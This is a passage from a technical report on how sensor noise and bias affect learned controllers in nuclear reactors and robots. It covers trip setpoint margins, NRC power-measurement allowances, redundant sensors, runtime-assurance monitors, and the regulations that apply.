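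Extra sensors can reduce noise without adding delay. If their errors are independent, averaging 15 sensors leaves 26% of the noise and averaging 100 leaves 10%. *Hypersonic Flow Control* reports a related effect in a simulated engine intake. With 15 pressure sensors instead of 100, the pressure at one monitored point oscillated more, and 10% noise at high back-pressure made the controller "highly reactive".

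Penalties on abrupt actions act directly on the motor commands. A test by Raffin and colleagues on a four-legged robot shows why they can be necessary. A network trained without noise or a smoothness penalty ran at 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, where its commands were jerky enough to risk damaging the motors. A controller that followed a simple rhythm, planning its movements without sensor feedback, reached 0.36 metres per second on the real robot. Other differences between the simulator and the robot also contributed to the network's slowdown, so the result does not show how much a penalty alone would have helped.

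### A fair baseline

For a fair comparison, the conventional controller needs the same filter and input signals as the learned one, and its gains should be tuned at the noise level used in training. The microreactor's PID controller had no filter and did not receive the drum angle as an input.

A filter would probably change the result of that test greatly. At 1% noise, under the same assumptions about the gains, a filter with α = 0.2 would reduce the fluctuation of the drum-speed command from 0.48° to about 0.08° per second. Filtering only the derivative term, a common compromise that avoids delaying the proportional response, would reduce it to about 0.14° per second. These figures cover only the direct effect of the noise, so it would take a simulation to check whether the loop still tracks well with the delay.

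The engineer should retune the gains after adding the filter. Likewise, the engineer should train the network with the filter in place, because adding it afterwards introduces a delay that was absent in training.

A better microreactor test would train the network and tune the PID controller at, say, 0.5% noise, with a similar number of simulated runs for each. It would then test each controller with and without the filter, on new noise sequences, and report drum movement as well as true tracking error. The PID controller could use the drum angle to adjust its gains. If the network still performed better, the result would be much stronger evidence for learned control than outperforming an unfiltered PID.

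### What training noise cannot correct

Suppose the only power sensor reads 83%. The true power could be 83% with no offset, or 80% with an offset of 3 points. If the plant responds to the controller in the same way in both cases, every later reading will also be the same, and so will the controller's actions. Training therefore cannot make the controller respond correctly in both cases. If training includes positive and negative offsets equally often, the best guess on average is zero offset.

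With a second, independent measurement, a controller can learn to tell the two cases apart. At the MIT reactor, for example, a controller that received both the neutron reading and the thermal power could learn to correct the offset between them if training included lasting offsets and the thermal measurement was accurate. Training with fresh random noise at every step would not teach this correction, because it only rewards averaging.

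Training on the wrong kind of error can fail, as the robot hand shows. Pei and colleagues trained it with random errors of 1 centimetre in the measured positions of the objects, and it kept more than 60% of its performance when those errors had a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. But when it was assembling a syringe, a large constant offset made it perform worse than a controller that received no information about the objects' positions.

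## How much safety margin does measurement error use up?

Measurement error can use up several percentage points of power in safety margin. Engineers set aside some of this margin in advance by making the protection system trip early. A controller can use up more by passing sensor noise and bias on to the true power. Noisy readings can also shut the plant down when nothing is wrong.

### From operating point to safety limit

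Four values determine a plant's safety margin. The percentages below are illustrative, and real safety limits often apply to the fuel or the coolant pressure rather than the power.

| Value | Example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point | 100% | The power that the controller aims for |
| Trip setpoint | 109% | The measured power at which the protection system shuts the reactor down |
| Analytical limit | 112% | The true power at which the accident analysis assumes that the shutdown begins |
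| Safety limit | 120% | The true power that the reactor must not exceed |

The gap between the analytical limit and the safety limit allows for the time the control rods take to act, during which power may keep rising. The gap between the setpoint and the analytical limit covers measurement error. US regulations require a setpoint low enough for the protective action to correct the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit, according to NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). This guide, Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.105, endorses the 2018 edition of standard 67.04.01 from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The current version, ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2025), reaffirms that edition. Plants may use other methods if they can show that these meet the regulations.

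The highest permissible setpoint, called the limiting trip setpoint, is

analytical limit − (√Σrᵢ² + B),

where the rᵢ are the independent random uncertainties of the measurement channel and B is the total of any biases that make it read low. If the random terms combine to 2% and the bias is 1%, an analytical limit of 112% gives a setpoint of 109%. The plant can choose a lower nominal setpoint for extra room.

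Each random term has to cover the error with 95% probability at 95% confidence, so the range has to be wider when there is less data. For Gaussian errors, it is about ±3.4 standard deviations with 10 calibration records and ±2.2 with 100. For a transmitter with a standard deviation of 0.6%, those ranges are ±2.0% and ±1.3%. If there is too little data for this estimate, the engineer has to use a bounding value and document the reason for it.

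Drift raises a similar problem. In an NRC example, a manufacturer expects a transmitter to drift by 0.25% of span in six months, but the transmitter stays in service for 24 months. If the drift continues in one direction, it adds up to 1% over the four six-month periods. If the drifts in those periods are independent, their root sum of squares is 0.5%. The standard advises using the larger figure for the setpoint, to leave enough room, but a smaller tolerance when technicians check the transmitter, because a wide tolerance could hide a fault.

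The NRC notes that inadequate allowances for drift and changing conditions caused operational problems at plants, and that some setpoints may have let plants run outside the conditions in their licences.

### The 2% power allowance

US accident analysis also allows for measurement error in the reactor's starting power. From 1974, the standard method for analysing a loss of coolant had to assume the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power, "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error". *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), the rule that relaxed this requirement, reports that the NRC searched the original hearing record and found no explanation for the choice of 2%. The agency concluded that the allowance was solely for error in measuring power.

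The NRC estimated that a 1% change in power changes the peak temperature of the fuel cladding in such an accident by about 15 °F. The full allowance therefore corresponds to about 30 °F (17 °C). Experiments suggested that other assumptions in the analysis overestimated the temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit, so the agency was willing to let plants use a smaller allowance if they could justify it.

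Plants usually reduce the error in their power measurement by measuring feedwater flow more accurately. They can then apply to raise their licensed power limit by less than 2%, which NRC's *Guidance on the Content of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate Applications* (2002) calls measurement uncertainty recapture. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, NRC raised the limit from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts of heat. If the accident analysis still assumes 102% of the old limit, it assumes a power only about 0.35% above the new limit.

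According to the NRC's interpretation, no part of the allowance was meant to cover fluctuations caused by a controller. A plant that has recaptured most of the allowance has less room for a learned controller that lets the true power fluctuate.

### Noise that moves the true power

Suppose the true power averages 101%, perhaps because the channel reads slightly low, and the limit is 103%. If the true power is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the probability that it exceeds the limit at any one sample is the share of a Gaussian distribution more than

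z = (103 − 101)/s

standard deviations above the average.

With 1% sensor noise in the single-variable loop at a gain of 0.2, the true power had a standard deviation of 0.33% when the noise was white and 0.90% when it was correlated.

| Noise | True-power deviation | z | Probability per sample | Margin needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.33% | 6.0 | About 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 points |
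| Correlated | 0.90% | 2.2 | About 1.3% | 4.3 points |

With five samples a second, white noise would put the power above the limit for about one sample every six years. Correlated noise would keep it above the limit for a total of 19 minutes a day. A tester who measured the noise level correctly but simulated it as white noise would underestimate the probability of exceeding the limit by a factor of about 13 million. The last column is probably more useful to a plant operator, because it shows that correlation alone uses up 2.7 points of margin.

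The figure of 10⁻⁹ is unreliable because it comes from the far tail of the Gaussian curve, where small errors in the assumptions change the probability enormously. A standard deviation 10% larger raises the probability about 25-fold. If one sample in 1,000 came from a rougher period with a standard deviation of 1% instead of 0.33%, the overall standard deviation would rise by only 0.4%, which no tester would notice. The probability, however, would rise about 23,000-fold, to about 2 in 100,000.

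If a tester knows only the average and the standard deviation, and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, the most that can be guaranteed is

probability ≤ 1/(1 + z²).

For z = 6 this bound is 2.7%. The real probability is almost certainly far lower, but showing that requires data about large deviations, and a more precise estimate of σ won't help.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) gives one way to collect that evidence without assuming a distribution. The controller starts with a large margin known to be safe and reduces it as evidence accumulates. In the paper's example, an evidence score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 each time a proposed smaller margin is sufficient and by 0.55 each time it is not. Once the score reaches 20, the controller can treat the risk of exceeding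 that margin as having been below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Reaching 20 from the starting score takes 62 successes in a row.

Trakas and colleagues developed the method for errors in a robot's model, but the arithmetic also applies to sensor noise. Even with the most favourable scoring, certifying a risk of 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion samples without a failure, or 19 years at five samples a second.

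### Bias that the controller passes on

Let the measured power be y = x + b, where x is the true power and b is a constant bias. A controller that drives the reading to the target r settles at y = r, so

x = r − b.

If the target is 100% and the channel reads 2 points low, b is −2 and the true power settles at 102%. This result does not depend on the gains, the network or the training method, as long as the controller brings the reading all the way to the target. The bias reduces the safety margin by the full 2 points, and the display shows 100% throughout.

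A controller that relies partly on another signal can behave differently. Suppose a network gives weight w to the power reading and 1 − w to the power it would normally expect at the present drum angle, and suppose that expectation is correct. It then settles where

w·(x + b − r) + (1 − w)·(x − r) = 0, so x = r − w·b.

With w = 0.5, the power is only 1 point too high. This might be an advantage of the microreactor networks if they do use the drum angle this way, though xenon would then cause its own offset.

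Bias can also delay the trip. If the protection channels have the same calibration error, a setpoint of 109% corresponds to a true power of 111%. The 3-point allowance in the example above would still cover this, but the unknown bias would use up 2 of those points, leaving 1 for random error.

### Unnecessary trips

The protection system acts on its own readings, which combine the plant's real movement with sensor noise. If the movement and noise are independent, with standard deviations s and σ, the readings have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²).

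Suppose a plant runs at an average of 100%, trips at 105%, and has protection channels with 1% noise. In the middle column below, a single channel above the setpoint trips the reactor. In the last column, two of three channels must exceed the setpoint at the same sample.

| True-power deviation | One channel, per sample | Two of three channels, per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | About 10⁻⁶ | About 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
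| 0.90% | About 10⁻⁴ | About 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Requiring two channels to agree works very well against independent sensor noise, but less well when the reactor's power is changing, because a real rise pushes all three readings up together. At five samples a second, the two-of-three system would go above the setpoint about once in 200 years with the steadier controller and about twice a day with the other. These figures also assume Gaussian tails, so the difference between the controllers is more reliable than the exact rates. In nearly all of these crossings, the true power would still be below 105%.

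The analytical limit restricts how far an operator can raise the setpoint to stop these trips, and filtering the protection channels would delay real trips. The remaining option is to run the plant at lower power. In the single-channel example, returning to one trip in a million samples would require reducing average power by about 1.4 points.

### What redundant sensors and heat balances can detect

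If three power channels each have independent noise of 0.5%, the difference between one channel and the average of the other two has a standard deviation of about 0.6%. An alarm set at three times this value would go off at 1.8%. Averaging 100 independent readings lowers the threshold to 0.18%, so the alarm would soon detect a lasting offset of 0.5% in one channel. A frozen reading, like the stuck signal in Lee and Kim's startup test, may be detectable even earlier because it stops fluctuating.

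Comparing channels cannot reveal an error that all three share. To find one, plant staff need a measurement that works differently, and in a power reactor this is usually the heat balance. For a plant that makes steam, the thermal power is approximately

P = W·(h_steam − h_feed),

where W is the feedwater flow and the two h values are the energy per kilogram of the steam leaving and the water entering.

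A 2% error in the flow causes a 2% error in the calculated power. Nuclear Engineering International, in an article favourable to one type of ultrasonic flowmeter, describes feedwater flow as the least reliable of the inputs over time. Deposits in a venturi make the flow reading too high, so the plant produces less power than it could. An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the flow reads 2% low, the heat balance gives 98% when the true power is 100%. Staff then adjust every neutron channel to 98%. This calibration is meant to remove shared errors, but here it gives every channel the same error, and the controller raises the true power to 102%.

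In January 2004, the NRC raised the licensed power of Fort Calhoun in Nebraska from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The increase relied on an ultrasonic flowmeter, but Westinghouse then told the plant's owner that the meter might not be accurate enough. The NRC restored the old limit in May, before the plant had used the new one.

Signal validation compares many different measurements through the physical laws that connect them. One form, data reconciliation, finds the set of values x̂ᵢ that obeys the plant's mass and energy balances while changing the readings yᵢ as little as possible:

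minimise Σ((x̂ᵢ − yᵢ)/σᵢ)².

In steady operation, for example, the feedwater flow should nearly equal the steam flow. If the feedwater flow reads 102% with an uncertainty of 0.5%, and the steam flow reads 100% with an uncertainty of 1%, both at one standard deviation, the reconciled value is 101.6%, closer to the more accurate instrument. The 2-point difference is 1.8 times its expected standard deviation, which is suspicious but just short of an alarm at the usual 95% level. NRC (2023) completed a safety evaluation of a reconciliation method for monitoring reactor power, submitted by the Electric Power Research Institute. Reconciliation still fails if the errors are consistent with the balances, such as when both flows read 2% low.

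*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for outvoting bad channels. If any q channels may be wrong by any amount, the channels left after removing any 2q must still determine the safety-relevant state. For identical sensors of one quantity, this requires at least 2q + 1 sensors, so three can tolerate one bad reading and five can tolerate two. In a three-sensor set, a fault common to all three makes q equal to 3, and voting no longer protects against it.

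The condition becomes much easier to meet if some channels are known to be trustworthy and can determine the state by themselves. The system can then tolerate errors in all the others. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile phone network, increasing the number of trusted channels from two to three raised the tolerable number of bad channels from one to six. The reactor equivalent would be a heat balance with its own well-calibrated instruments. These results assume that the good channels give exact readings, so they are only a starting point for real sensors.

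### Backup controllers and limit monitors

Engineers can also limit what the learned controller can do. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes a shield, which rejects or replaces an unsafe command, from a safety filter, which changes the command as little as possible. In runtime assurance, a monitor switches to a trusted backup controller when the plant leaves a permitted region. The paper recommends reporting which sensors each method depends on, because a monitor that reads the same faulty channel as the controller will miss the same error.

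The monitor also needs a margin. Suppose a backup controller can recover from any true power up to 106%, and the reading may be wrong by up to 1.5 points in either direction. The monitor has to switch to the backup when the reading reaches 104.5%, in case the true power is already 106%. But the true power may then be only 103%, so the learned controller is guaranteed to stay in charge only below 103%. Measurement error has used up 3 points, twice the largest possible error, of the 6 between 100% and the recovery limit.

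Al-Eryani proves a general version of this trade-off for plants with many sensors. The monitor works out every state that is consistent with the readings, and switches to the backup if even one of them is beyond the trigger τ. If the learned controller is supposed to run undisturbed up to τ₀, this is possible only when

2v/γ ≤ τ − τ₀.

Here v is the largest total noise over the monitor's observation window, and γ measures how clearly the safety-relevant state shows up in the readings. The left side is the range of states that the monitor cannot distinguish. The monitor never misses a dangerous state as long as the noise stays within v, however large v is, but more noise makes the backup take over more often.

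In the network model, a load of 1 is an overload, τ is 0.30, τ₀ is 0.20 and γ is 0.913. With v = 0.03, the indistinguishable range is 0.066, which fits within the 0.10 between τ₀ and τ. With v = 0.1, the range is 0.219, which does not fit. The range reaches 0.10 at about v = 0.046. Al-Eryani says the learned controller cannot run at all beyond that point, but this seems too strong. By the same formula, it could still run undisturbed at loads up to about 0.08 when v = 0.1, and this limit would not fall to zero until v reached about 0.14.

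The safety guarantee depends on a correct value for v, the assumed bound on sensor noise, so a real monitor is safe only as often as its noise stays within that bound. A shared bias larger than the bound defeats the monitor entirely. Delay can also make a monitor unsafe. In one simulation with deliberately falsified readings but no noise, a monitor that used the state from the start of its observation window switched too late, while one that projected the state forward to the present kept the system safe.

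A less cautious monitor gives the learned controller more room to operate but requires better information. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) calculates the safe region during operation from current conditions, instead of applying one conservative region everywhere. In three test runs with a limit of 1 metre on sideways deviation, the backup took over only three times, for at most 1.05 seconds. Whether such a region would remain safe with a biased sensor probably depends on how much error the designer included in the calculation.

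### What regulators and standards require

None of the main regulatory documents or standards appears to set a noise test for learned plant controllers that specifies a noise level, a number of runs and a pass mark. The setpoint rules come closest to numerical requirements, but they apply to the protection channels, not the controller.

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI, which they state represents neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). According to a summary in Nuclear Engineering International, *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, its subjects include how to manage a system based on the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. The paper also recommends existing principles of safety engineering, which would include allowing for sensor failure. This gives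 developers good reasons to run a noise test, but the paper does not explain how to run one.

NRC's analysis of US rules identified eight categories of possible gaps. One is that pre-startup testing programmes may omit AI, and others concern periodic testing and software for critical applications. Nuclear Engineering International reports that AI systems may need additional testing before operation. A noise test could be part of pre-startup or periodic testing, and repeating it would make sense because sensors age. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications, and its page on the subject is now titled *Super Intelligence*.

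NRC planned to complete an overhaul of the wider US rules by 23 November 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). One proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from the general design criteria without an exemption. Those criteria include the instrumentation and protection system requirements on which the setpoint guide is based. A developer should check the final rules before relying on the present ones, although the proposal does not necessarily weaken setpoint practice.

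Slides from 2023, published by the NRC, describe a document the IAEA was then preparing on deploying AI in nuclear plants. The IAEA planned to give guidance on verification, validation and fitness for purpose at different levels of autonomy and safety significance. Such guidance could include a noise test, though the outline does not mention one.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures but sets no noise level. AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity counts as high-risk. A learned controller that only follows demand might not, especially if a separate system provides protection. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new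 dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses named directly in the Act, such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 describes formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within a given range for every input in a chosen region. Formal methods are useful for checking a controller's local gain, but the user has to choose the region and the acceptable change in output. A bound on the network alone also does not show how the plant will behave once the controller's actions affect the readings it receives.

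### Does a separate protection system limit the risk?

The best argument for tolerating an imperfect learned controller is that it cannot prevent a shutdown, because the protection system has its own sensors and logic. The July demonstration at PUR-1 relied on this arrangement. If the controller responds badly to noise, the reactor trips and the operator loses some production, so on this view a noise test is mainly about performance and cost.

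This argument is sound for large, fast errors if two conditions hold. The protection channels must not share the controller's measurement error, and the accident analysis must cover everything the controller can do to the plant, such as moving every drum at full speed in the wrong direction. A hardware limit on drum speed would make the second condition easier to meet.

The protection system does little about a small, lasting error. If the trip setpoint is 109%, a controller with a biased sensor could hold the true power at 103% for months without a trip. An accident during that time would start from a higher power than the 102% assumed in the traditional analysis. The calibration error at PUR-1 went unnoticed for about a year.

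Frequent trips are a safety cost in themselves. The expected rate of accidents in which the protection fails is

demands per year × probability of failure per demand.

If the system fails once in 100,000 demands, for example, a plant with one demand a year would have a failure every 100,000 years on average, and a plant with 20 demands a year would have one every 5,000 years. Each trip also changes temperatures quickly, which strains metal parts, and the plant then has to remove the heat that the fuel keeps producing. Operators who see many false trips may also start to doubt real ones.

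The independent system is therefore a good reason to allow cautious trials of learned controllers, but noise tests are still needed because a controller that doubles the number of trips doubles this part of the risk, even if the protection works as designed. Testers can measure the effect by simulating each protection channel with its own noise and setpoints, then reporting the expected number of trips per year for both the learned controller and the one it would replace.
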